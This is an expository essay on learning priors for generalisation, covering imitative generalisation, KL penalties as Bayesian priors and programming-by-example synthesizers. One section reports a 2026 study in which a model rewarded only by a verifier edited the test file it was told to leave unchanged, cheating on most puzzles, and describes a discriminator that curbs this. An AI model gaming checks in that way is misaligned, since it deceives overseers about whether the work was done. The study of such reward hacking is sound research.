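Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a method that Christiano proposed the year before. The learner searches for written instructions instead of network weights, because people can judge instructions but not weights. In her example, the task is to name the breed of dog in a photo. The labellers know about dogs in general but not about individual breeds. They have a large collection of labelled photos and want labels for a second collection that differs from the first.

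1. People compare pairs of candidate instructions and say which is more plausible. From these comparisons, a network learns to predict log Prior(z), where z is a set of instructions.
2. People look at a photo x, with z beside it, and judge how likely each label y is if z is correct. A second network learns to predict log P(y | x, z).
3. A search program looks for the instructions with the highest total score on the labelled photos. As it moves on to new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those as well, and both networks train on the new judgements.
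4. People receive the winning instructions and use them to label a random sample of the new photos.
5. A final network learns to imitate those labels, and then labels the remaining new photos.

The score in the third step is

log Prior(z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z)

This is the logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood, so the winning instructions are the ones a person would think most probable if she had time to study every photo in the first collection. In practice, nobody has to consider more than one photo at a time.

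In the fourth step, people carry the rule from the old photos to the new ones. The networks only handle cases like those they trained on, which is what they do best. However, this controls only the average quality of their answers. Suppose the final network trains on 10,000 human labels, then labels 100,000 further cases, and gives a disastrous answer on average once in every 100,000 cases. It has a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. A network that imitated people only while they were checking it would also pass their checks.

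### Huskies on snow and huskies on grass

In Barnes's example, every husky in the labelled photos is on snow, while some huskies in the new photos are on grass. One candidate instruction describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another is to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the photo has a lot of white pixels. Both fit the labelled photos. People prefer the first, but a network trained directly on those photos is probably no more likely to learn it than the second.

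Suppose we use people's judgements to assign the dog rule a natural-log prior of −5 and the snow rule −15. The gap of 10 means prior odds of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the dog rule. If both rules fit every photo equally well, the likelihood terms cancel and the dog rule scores 10 higher, however many photos there are.

But the rules may not fit equally well. Other breeds also look like wolves, so a labeller following the dog rule might be only 80% sure that a photo shows a husky. White pixels are easier to check, so a labeller following the snow rule might be 98% sure. The snow rule then gains about 0.2 on each husky. Fifty huskies cancel the gap, and with any more the snow rule wins. Steiner makes the general point that a good prior isn't enough if an undesirable rule reliably fits the data better. As with the red flags on the urgent emails, more examples from the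 same collection only make the problem worse.

A single photo of a husky on grass would help a lot. If the snow rule gives that photo a 1% chance of showing a husky and the dog rule gives it 80%, the dog rule gains about 4.4, as much as the snow rule gains from 22 photos of huskies on snow.

The search might also find better instructions than either of these, such as "a husky looks like a wolf, and the huskies in the first collection happen to be on snow". A labeller who knows which collection a photo comes from can use the snow for the old photos and ignore it for the new ones. If people give these instructions a log prior of −8, and the instructions fit as well as the snow rule, they score higher than the dog rule from the fifteenth husky onward and never score lower than the snow rule.

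All this requires knowing the size of the gap, which pairwise comparisons measure poorly. Suppose people prefer each rule in proportion to how probable they find it. They would choose the snow rule about once in 22,000 comparisons if the gap were 10, and about once in three million if it were 15. A few thousand comparisons could not distinguish the two, yet the snow rule needs 50 huskies to close a gap of 10 and 75 to close a gap of 15.

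Lookup rules, which simply list the photos with their labels, raise another problem. An entry such as "photo 17 shows a husky" is believable, so a judge who rates whether the list sounds reasonable won't mark it down. The score requires her to rate how probable each entry would have seemed before she knew the labels, and the method rejects lists only if she does so. If there are 120 breeds and she has no other clue, each entry should carry a penalty of ln 120, or about 4.8. A labeller who follows the list instead of the dog rule gains only about 0.22 per photo, so the list never overtakes the dog rule.

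### What the instructions could look like

Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. One core difficulty is choosing a form for z. Text is the easiest form for people to judge, but a search program has no gradient to follow through a long string of words. Barnes suggests that people could propose descriptions of the breeds, and a network could learn to imitate their proposals to guide the search.

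Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People recognise many things without being able to say how, and a written guide to dog breeds would probably teach less than a set of photos. Diagrams could help with breeds because people see well. Barnes is much less sure what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

Barnes's alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". The search would adjust the weights and the notes together, starting from a network already trained on the labelled photos. People could use parts of such a network without understanding how those parts work. She imagines a blind labeller, who would find written instructions for processing pixels almost useless but could work with detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats.

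The notes can be wrong, however. A circuit that detects snow but is labelled a husky detector would do just as well on the labelled photos. The prior must therefore cover whether the notes match the network's structure. A person who saw that the snow detector could trigger the husky detector, with no contribution from ears or tail, would find the note implausible. Nobody knows whether people could check a large network this way.

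Christiano later said he expected z to be about as large as the weights of an ordinary network trained on the same data, and perhaps to look much like them. He worried that the method might then only restate the original problem. Barnes compares the method to Chris Olah's proposal, Microscope AI, in which researchers would train a network, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network to make decisions. Both proposals need a version of the network's knowledge that people can understand, and there may not be one.

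### Judging more than anyone can read

If z is as long as a library, no single person can judge it. Christiano proposes giving the judges help from other models. In debate, two models argue about the right label for a photo, assuming that everything in z is true. They quote short passages from z, and a person decides which model has the better case. In amplification, the person breaks a question into smaller ones and hands them to models trained to answer as she would. Both methods seem well suited to labelling a photo, because only a few passages in z will be relevant. The prior is harder to judge because it concerns the whole of z.

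Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed this in *Learning the Smooth Prior* (2022). Suppose z consists of a thousand statements, each 99% likely to be true, and its prior is the probability that all of them are true. If the statements are independent, that probability is about 0.00004, which gives a log prior of −10. If they are all rewordings of one statement, the probability is 99% and the log prior is −0.01. This difference is as large as the gap between the dog rule and the snow rule, and it comes entirely from how the statements are related.

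An example from Irving suggests that it would not work to sort the statements by topic, judge each topic separately and multiply the results. A language model can move from a statement about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes in many small steps, each of which changes the meaning only slightly. The first and last statements are unrelated, but no step marks the boundary between their topics.

Irving also considered working out the prior from small groups of statements that a person could judge together. This is impossible in general, as an example with a fair four-sided die shows. Suppose three claims say that the next roll will be 1 or 2, 1 or 3, and 1 or 4. Each claim has a probability of one half, and the probability that any two are true together is one quarter, as is the probability that all three are. If the third claim is changed to "2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and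 pairs stay the same, but all three can no longer be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore cite every pair as evidence that the whole set is credible.

The method could still work if z never contained such patterns, or if every misleading argument had a short rebuttal that a person could follow. Checking either condition would first require classifying the patterns that mislead.

### The KL penalty as a prior

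Developers of language models already use a penalty that acts as a prior over answers. It is the KL penalty, which kept the lesson narrow in the fine-tuning experiments with harmful advice. In reinforcement learning, training looks for answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) r(y) − β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log [π(y) / π<sub>0</sub>(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer *y*, π<sub>0</sub> is a reference model (usually the model before this training), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the new model gives every answer the same probability as the reference model, and positive otherwise.

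The best π has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C

where C is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y), which gives β log [π*(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y)] + β log C. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log C − β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π*, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood.

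For any two answers *a* and *b*, the formula gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π<sub>0</sub>(a) / π<sub>0</sub>(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the two answers keep their original odds. Suppose a model is trained with verifiable rewards on a hard train puzzle. The reference model states the intended rule in 2% of attempts, lists the trains in 10%, and otherwise gives an answer that fails. The verifier gives both the rule and the list a reward of 1.

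| | Intended rule | List | Failing answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 4.5% | 22.5% | 73% |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 15.9% | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0.03% |

The list is five times as common as the rule in every row. Weakening the penalty removes the failing answers but doesn't change the rule's share of the accepted ones. The list therefore ends up more common whenever the reference model gave it a higher probability than the true rule. At β = 0.1, the rule would need 0.16 more reward than the list to become equally common. If the reference model had written a list only once in a million attempts, the same formula would have protected the user, because the rule would have stayed 20,000 times as common as the list.

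A reference model trained on human writing carries some information about what people find plausible, but π<sub>0</sub> measures how often the model would write an answer, not how credible people would find it. The penalty therefore treats a rule that is hard to discover as improbable, even if the rule would convince everyone immediately. Imitative generalisation avoids this mistake because people judge rules that a search has already found.

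### Learning a plausibility check from demonstrations

In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested a way of adding a plausibility score to a verifier's reward. They trained a discriminator on the demonstrations and the model's own answers, as in adversarial imitation learning. The reward for an answer is

(1 if the verifier accepts it, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer earns a high reward only if it passes the check and also looks like something a demonstrator would have produced. The discriminator keeps training alongside the model, so if the model overuses a trick, the discriminator can learn to recognise it.

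In one test, Damani and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that required combining three or four whole numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution file and a test file, and the verifier ran one against the other. The instructions said to leave the test file unchanged, but the model could pass by altering it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which used this cheat, then continued with reinforcement learning.

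The model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file when its only reward came from the verifier. Adding the discriminator raised the share of puzzles it really solved from 20% to 60%, almost as high as for a model rewarded on the original tests. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell back to about 1%.

A KL penalty did not stop the model from cheating. Damani and colleagues used the verifier's reward with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the model cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles each time. They attribute this to the penalty applying to each token separately, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. But the token penalties add up to a penalty on the whole answer, so it seems more likely that β was too small.

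A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the fine-tuned model solves a puzzle honestly 20% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. A model that always cheats then has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from the fine-tuned model, which at β = 0.01 reduces a reward of 1 by 0.023. The optimal model produces two honest solutions for each cheat, and its penalty is 0.012. The difference of 0.011 is probably too small to stop the model from learning a trick that works on every puzzle.

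The discriminator creates a much larger difference. Given enough data, the best discriminator assigns an answer the probability ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is how common that kind of answer is among the demonstrations and π is how common it is among the model's accepted answers. If cheats make up 10% of the demonstrations and 96% of the accepted answers, a cheat gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.96), or about 0.09, and an honest solution gets about 0.96.

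By the same formula, honest solutions lose their advantage once cheats make up 10% of the accepted answers, as they do among the demonstrations. The actual rate was lower, perhaps because the discriminator could tell the model's cheats from o4-mini's in some other way. If most of the demonstrations had cheated, the method would probably have taught cheating. Damani and colleagues say that it will not always prevent cheating.

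When Damani and colleagues added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a cheat that the discriminator had detected still received the verifier's full point, and performance on the puzzles was much worse.

The other two tests used human demonstrations. In one, a model with 7 billion weights learned to repair faulty programs from 22,000 examples with human fixes. Trained on the verifier's reward alone, it tended to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to. With the discriminator added, its accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and its edits stayed about as small as the human ones. The discriminator's reward alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

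The remaining test was story writing, where another language model acted as the verifier, choosing between the model's story and a human one. After training on this judge's choices alone, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. With the discriminator, the stories were more varied and their share of wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the share reached with the judge alone. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. They avoided this by giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead, which means someone still has to decide which features should count as plausible.

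The method also needs many demonstrations, and Damani and colleagues leave learning from only a few to future work. A developer might address this by training one discriminator on many people's answers to many puzzles, then using it for a new user who gives only a handful of examples. For the train puzzles, such a discriminator would probably learn to reject rules that just list train names, because people state rules in terms of colours and lengths. It would probably score "has a red car" and "has a short car" about equally, since a person could have written either.

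## Programs from examples: ranking, inferring intent and asking

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs with the outputs she wants, and a tool called a synthesizer searches for a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. She can then check its results on the rest of her data and reject the program if they are wrong. One more example can often distinguish between two rules with the same plausibility score. But extra examples take her time, so much of the research has focused on finding the intended program with fewer of them.

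### What a small language leaves out

Synthesizers usually search a small language made for one kind of task. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) used a language in which every program is a chain of operations, each applied to the previous result. A chain might split a text into words, group the identical words and count each group. The language has no way to write "if the input is this, answer that", so a chain that fits several examples with different answers has to compute those answers from the inputs instead of looking them up in a table.

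The restriction also keeps the search small. One task was to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text. The synthesizer had 19 operations, and the intended program used six. There are about 47 million ways to put six of those operations in a row, but only 118,261 of them are valid programs. In the rest, some operation cannot work on the result of the previous one.

A program can still contain part of a lookup rule. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, discuss text-editing languages that let programs include fixed text. Suppose a user turns 19-11-1995 into 19/11 and 10-11-2012 into 10/11. She probably wants the day and the month, but a program that copies the day and then adds "/11" also fits both rows. That program reads the day from each date but stores the month as fixed text,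 as a lookup rule would.

Many general programs also remain. In 14 tasks, Peleg and colleagues counted the programs that were no longer than the intended one and fit one initial example, or two for the stream of bits.

| Task | Operations in intended program | Valid programs | Fits | Candidates an expert saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop every fifth letter | 3 | 280 | 4 | 2 |
| Most frequent letter pair | 6 | 118,261 | 674 | 4 |
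| Most frequent word | 4 | 4,853 | 126 | 5 |
| Count lines in a file | 2 | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Count non-empty lines | 3 | 1,664 | 29 | 2 |
| Group anagrams | 6 | 13,554 | 12 | 3 |
| Histogram of numbers | 5 | 4,208 | 37 | 3 |
| Median of a list | 4 | 71,211 | 1,663 | 6 |
| Positive numbers in a list | 2 | 190 | 17 | 3 |
| Check a sudoku square | 5 | 1,602 | 118 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 120 | 2 | 2 |
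| Next integer from a stream of bits | 4 | 3,717 | 101 | 2 |
| Count hashtags | 7 | 11,527 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the next three values | 4 | 60,479 | 125 | 2 |

The number of programs that fit the examples ranges from 2 to 1,663, with a median of 33. Some may do the same thing as the intended program on every input, so the number of different rules could be smaller.

For the last column, one of the researchers, who knew the intended program, answered each wrong candidate with an example that ruled out as many others as possible. Even for the median, five further examples were enough. An ordinary user doesn't see the list of rival programs, so she may need many more.

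### Why the shortest program is often wrong

When several programs fit, the synthesizer needs a ranking function, which scores each program and puts the highest first. This function serves as a prior. FlashFill, Excel's fill-from-examples feature, uses one to decide which results to show. FlashFill grew out of Gulwani's 2011 paper and has been part of Excel since 2013. The early rankings were hand-written rules of thumb. In 2015, Rishabh Singh and Gulwani described how to learn the ranking from tasks with known answers. Their method adjusts the weights on features of the programs until a correct program scores above the incorrect ones.

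According to Kumar and colleagues, rankings for text editing mostly favour short and simple programs. One of their examples turns "Mohan Kumar" into "Kumar" and "Merve Williams" into "Williams". Both first names have five letters, so "take everything from the seventh character on" fits. In their language, this program is shorter than one that looks for the space, but it would turn "Al Jones" into "es".

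The letter-pair task shows how short programs that fit the examples can delay the intended one. The first example was a string of 29 letters in which "bd" was the most frequent pair, and the string also ended in "bd". The synthesizer offered the shortest program that fit, which took the last two letters. The user replied that "cababc" should give "ab", and the next program took the second and third letters. She then replied that "bcaaab" should give "aa", and got a program that returned the alphabetically earliest pair, ignoring the first pair in the string. The synthesizer reached a program that counts the pairs only after a fourth example, in which "xyzzzy" gives "zz".

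Short programs can also be far too broad. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, worked with regular expressions, which are compact patterns that describe sets of strings. Their strings contained only 0s and 1s, so the pattern `[01]*` matches every string and is the shortest pattern that fits any set of strings the user wants to match. A ranking by length would have returned it every time, so they could not use one even as a baseline.

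A learned ranking can avoid some of these errors, but it chooses the same program for everyone who gives the same examples. Kumar and colleagues gave PROSE, Microsoft's toolkit for programming by example, three rows in which ABCD_12 becomes 12, BDJ_535 becomes 535 and GE_443 becomes 443. The user wanted everything after the underscore, but PROSE returned a program that extracts the last number, so B_DS2345 became 2345 instead of DS2345. Another user might have given the same rows and wanted the last number. Changing the third row to GE_D443, with the answer D443, ruled out the last-number program.

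### Why this example and not another?

The user's choice of example can supply information that a ranking lacks. Someone who wants a listener to understand her will tend to avoid examples that invite a likely misunderstanding. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this idea into a model of human conversation in 2012, called Rational Speech Acts, and Yewen Pu and colleagues applied it to programming by example in 2020. The model has three parts, where *r* is a rule, *e* is an example and P(r) is the prior:

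Literal listener: L<sub>0</sub>(r | e) ∝ P(r) × fit(r, e)

Informative speaker: S<sub>1</sub>(e | r) ∝ L<sub>0</sub>(r | e)

Pragmatic listener: L<sub>1</sub>(r | e) ∝ P(r) × S<sub>1</sub>(e | r)

Here fit(r, e) is 1 if rule r fits example e and 0 otherwise. The literal listener keeps every rule that fits. The informative speaker prefers examples from which the literal listener would recover her rule. The pragmatic listener assumes that such a speaker chose the examples and infers the rule from that assumption.

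Suppose the only candidate rules are "even numbers" and "powers of two", with equal priors, and the user can show either 8 or 6. Both rules fit 8, but only "even numbers" fits 6.

| | Even numbers | Powers of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal listener after 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Literal listener after 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Speaker shows 8 | 33% | 100% |
| Speaker shows 6 | 67% | 0% |
| Pragmatic listener after 8 | 25% | 75% |
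| Pragmatic listener after 6 | 100% | 0% |

A speaker with powers of two in mind can only show 8. A speaker who wants even numbers has a choice, and 6 is twice as good for her, because it leads the literal listener to her rule with probability 1 instead of ½. She therefore shows 8 only a third of the time. After 8, the odds are 1 to ⅓ in favour of powers of two, which is 75%. (The size principle, which assumes that she picks at random from the numbers that fit, would give 67%.)

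With several examples, the synthesizer assumes the user chooses them one at a time and multiplies their probabilities. Vaithilingam and colleagues work through a case with four patterns and four possible strings. The user shows 0000 and 0010, which both fit two of the patterns, one for strings of two or more characters that end in 0 and one for any string. The literal listener gives each of these patterns 50%, while the pragmatic listener gives the narrower one 66%, because a user who wanted any string could have shown 0111, which does not end in 0.

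Vaithilingam and colleagues recruited 30 people, mostly graduate students, to test whether this helps real users. Each participant saw a pattern and typed strings to get a synthesizer to infer it. They did this for four patterns, once with a pragmatic listener and once with a literal one, without knowing which was which. Half the participants could enter only strings that the pattern matches, while the rest could also enter strings that it should not match.

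Among participants who could give only matching strings, the pragmatic synthesizer found the pattern in 57 of 60 attempts and the literal one in 29 of 60. Among those who could also give non-matching strings, the two were nearly equal, with 59 and 58 successes. Across both groups, the pragmatic synthesizer needed a median of two examples per task and the literal one needed five. Participants said that non-matching strings were harder to think of, and 26 of the 30 preferred the pragmatic synthesizer.

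The literal synthesizer was a weak baseline because it picked at random among the patterns that fit, so the study does not show how much the pragmatic synthesizer would gain over a well-tuned ranking. The study also covered only 350 patterns and 2,047 strings. The calculation compares every rule with every possible example, which is far too slow for a full programming language.

### Training on informative examples

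Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, avoided the size problem by doing the calculation during training. They first trained two small language models on randomly chosen examples, one to propose examples for a given pattern and the other to propose patterns for given examples. For each new pattern, they sampled a limited number of examples and rival patterns, and used the speaker formula to pick the most informative example. They repeated this to build a list of examples, then trained both models on the results. The final synthesizer went through five rounds of this process, with 1,024 patterns in each.

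Eleven participants then tried to communicate 340 patterns, using up to ten examples for each, this time in a realistic language with letters and digits rather than only 0s and 1s. The starting model, trained only on random examples, found 43.4% of its patterns. A version trained further on 400 sets of examples written by people found 58.7%, and the version trained on generated examples found 66.1%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so the generated examples did about as well as the human ones, although the researchers still used 40 human sets to decide when to stop training.

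Two patterns from the study show what training changed. In one, the user wanted a 4 followed by at least two As and gave an example with a long run of As. The starting model produced "one or more As", while the trained model produced "two or more", since a user who would accept 4A could have shown it. In the other, the user wanted any capital letters followed by two to four i's, but all her examples used A or B. The starting model's pattern allowed only As or only Bs, which is close to a lookup rule, while the trained model's pattern allowed any capital letter.

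### When the user isn't choosing carefully

All this depends on the user picking her examples with some care. Suppose she types 8 because it is the first number that comes to mind, whichever rule she wants. The 8 is then no evidence about the rule, so the probability of powers of two should be 50%, but the pragmatic listener still puts it at 75%.

The mistake matters more if one rule is more common. Suppose 60% of users want even numbers, 40% want powers of two, and everyone types 8. A literal listener with this prior guesses even numbers and is right 60% of the time. A pragmatic listener with the same prior gives 64% probability to powers of two, so it guesses that rule and is right only 40% of the time.

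Four of the 30 people in the pattern study did behave carelessly, typing as many matching strings as they could without looking at the synthesizer's guesses. Participants also knew that their task was to communicate a pattern, which was on the screen with an explanation. Someone tidying a spreadsheet is more likely to fill in the top few rows, and the order of the rows has nothing to do with her rule.

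The top rows can, by bad luck, fit more than one rule. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user extracts 07 from 07-07-1999, 02 from 02-02-1955 and 10 from 10-10-2002. These rows don't show whether she wants the first number or the second, but on 09-07-1995 the two rules give 09 and 07. Reasoning about her choice of examples doesn't help either, because these dates are equally uninformative under both rules.

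Kumar and colleagues propose a neural network that warns the user about such rows before the synthesizer runs. It looks for pieces of the output that have the same length in every row, start or end at the same position, contain the same text, consist of the same type of character, or occur more than once in the input. The user can then change a row or add one, but she has to work out which row would help.

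### What another example costs

Writing a good example is slow, even for programmers. Peleg and colleagues gave 32 developers up to three of the 14 tasks. One group could respond to a wrong program only by giving another example, a second only by marking parts of the program to keep or remove, and a third could do both. Developers who could only give examples took a median of 71 seconds per response on the most-frequent-word task, 132 on the histogram task and 168 on the non-empty-lines task. Those who could only mark parts of the program took 50 to 61 seconds.

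Total times did not differ detectably between developers who could only mark parts and those who gave examples. On the task of finding the most frequent word, the first group went through 22 rounds on average, compared with about four for the second. Marking alone also led to more errors. Depending on the task, 57% to 87% of finished sessions ended with a program that worked correctly, compared with 73% to 100% for examples alone.

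Developers sometimes rejected a program for a reason that no example could express. Reversing a list twice, for instance, doesn't change a program's output, so no example can rule it out. In two of the tasks, 18 of the 22 sessions with examples alone ended with a correct program that contained a pointless step. One developer complained that the synthesizer "insists on using take (5) no matter what I do". Such steps won't bother users who never see the program, but they give someone who has to maintain the code a reason to reject it.

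### Asking where the candidates disagree

The synthesizer can find a useful example itself, because it has the candidates and can run them. An input on which they give different outputs is called a distinguishing input. For "even numbers" and "powers of two", 6 is a distinguishing input, but 8 isn't because it fits both rules.

The spreadsheet user who typed IBM, POPL and ICSE could have used this kind of help. Her four candidate rules all disagree on "YouTube", so if the synthesizer asks her what that row should contain, one answer leaves one rule. "Foundations of Software Engineering" is a worse question, because two of the rules agree on it and her answer could leave both. (Systems that learn rewards can ask about imagined situations for the same reason.)

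*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that work this way. Mayer and colleagues' FlashProg asks the user for the output on inputs where the candidates differ. A later system, SampleSy, picks the input whose least helpful answer would still eliminate the most candidates. These systems require the user to produce the output herself, which might mean retyping a table or marking every face in a crowded photo. They also choose from a fixed collection of inputs and stop when the remaining programs agree on all of it, so those programs may still differ on new data.

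Barnaby and colleagues replace labelling with multiple-choice questions. In their illustration, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and she gives one edited photo as an example. The candidate programs include blurring everyone but Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, and everyone but the person on the far left. The question describes an imaginary photo in which Alice is blonde and smiling but not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left. Alice chooses who should stay unblurred, and each choice matches one candidate: only Alice, Alice and X, Alice and Y, or none of these.

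Their tool, Socrates, builds such questions from the programs' code. It works out the conditions under which pairs of candidates must differ, then looks for a short condition that separates many pairs. It groups the candidates by what they do under that condition and merges the groups into at most four answers of similar size. A language model, GPT-4o, puts the question into words. A question is guaranteed to eliminate at least

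1 − (size of the largest group) / (number of candidates)

of the candidates. Four equal groups eliminate 75%, so five perfect questions would reduce 1,024 programs to one.

The 157 test tasks involved reshaping tables, reorganising JSON data, editing batches of images and searching for images. Each began with two examples and a list of candidate programs that fit them. The lists averaged 50 programs for tables and 1,096 for image editing. Socrates ended with a correct program on every task. Among the earlier methods, SampleSy did so on 77.5% of the table and JSON tasks, LearnSy on 76.2% of the same tasks, and SmartLabel on 85.5% of the image tasks. Most of their failures came from programs that gave the same outputs on the stored inputs but different outputs on other inputs.

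The 100% figure assumes that the intended program is on the list and that the user never makes a mistake. Barnaby and colleagues ensured both by including the intended program and simulating a user who always answered correctly. They also had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question. The table combines the students' times with the average number of questions in the simulated runs to estimate how long a whole task would take a user.

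| | Right answers: choosing | Right answers: labelling | Seconds per question: choosing | Seconds per question: labelling | Minutes per task: choosing | Minutes per task: labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables | 94% | 87% | 61 | 99 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| JSON | 78% | 54% | 60 | 71 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Image editing | 88% | 58% | 46 | 39 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Image search | 92% | 58% | 26 | 21 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

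Overall, the students got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and 64.1% of the labelling questions. They took an average of 48 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question and 56 to answer a labelling question, but the difference was statistically significant only for tables. On JSON, the multiple-choice method would take longer in total, because it asks an average of 5.6 questions, compared with 2.6 for SampleSy. The user also waits three to eight seconds while Socrates prepares each question.

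Socrates discards every candidate that disagrees with an answer, so one mistake permanently removes the intended program. At an error rate of 11.5% per question, a user has a 61% chance of answering four questions in a row correctly, if mistakes are independent. At the students' accuracy for labelling, the chance is only 17%, though a wrong label may match none of the candidates, which would let the synthesizer detect the mistake. Both methods are therefore likely to succeed much less often with real users than with simulated ones.

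A synthesizer could lower the weight of candidates instead of discarding them. If two candidates start out equally likely and the user's answers are right 88.5% of the time, one answer raises the probability of the candidate it favours to 88.5%, and a second answer that agrees raises it to about 98%. The second question would take the user about another 48 seconds, and it would not help if she misread both questions in the same way.

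### Language models as synthesizers

A tool that uses a language model does not need a small language made for the task, because the model can write programs in a general language such as Python. But Python can express any lookup table, so the search again includes lookup rules. The tool then has to rank programs by how probable they are under the language model.

Early results with language models were poor. Vaduguru and colleagues replayed their participants' examples to GPT-3.5, which found 7.4% of the patterns. GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because the participants had been responding to other models' guesses. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and Ellis that still found a substantial gap between language models and hand-engineered systems at programming by example. Neither result is much evidence of how well the models of 2026 perform.

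The 2026 paper treats the language model as a prior over Python programs, updates each program's weight as examples arrive, and calculates which input to ask about next. With most of the models tested, this method beat an agent that relied on the language model alone on CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden programs from their inputs and outputs. The largest improvement in accuracy was 22 percentage points, and the largest reduction in examples needed was 10.5. These results suggest that a model can be good at proposing programs without being good at choosing inputs that distinguish between them. The benchmark's answers contain no human errors, so a real user would probably see a smaller gain.

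It is less clear whether a model will ask a user questions without being told to. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) states that language models do not, by default, recognise ambiguous instructions or ask for clarification. It supports this with a 2023 study of instructions rather than examples. There is little evidence on whether current models ask for clarification when a user's examples are ambiguous.

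A developer can have the model write several programs that fit the user's rows, run them all on the rest of the spreadsheet, and show the user a row where the results differ. This can be done whether or not the model produces a clarifying question itself. It works only if one of the programs is the intended one or behaves like it. If every program makes the same wrong assumption, they will agree on every row, and there will be no differing results to show the user.
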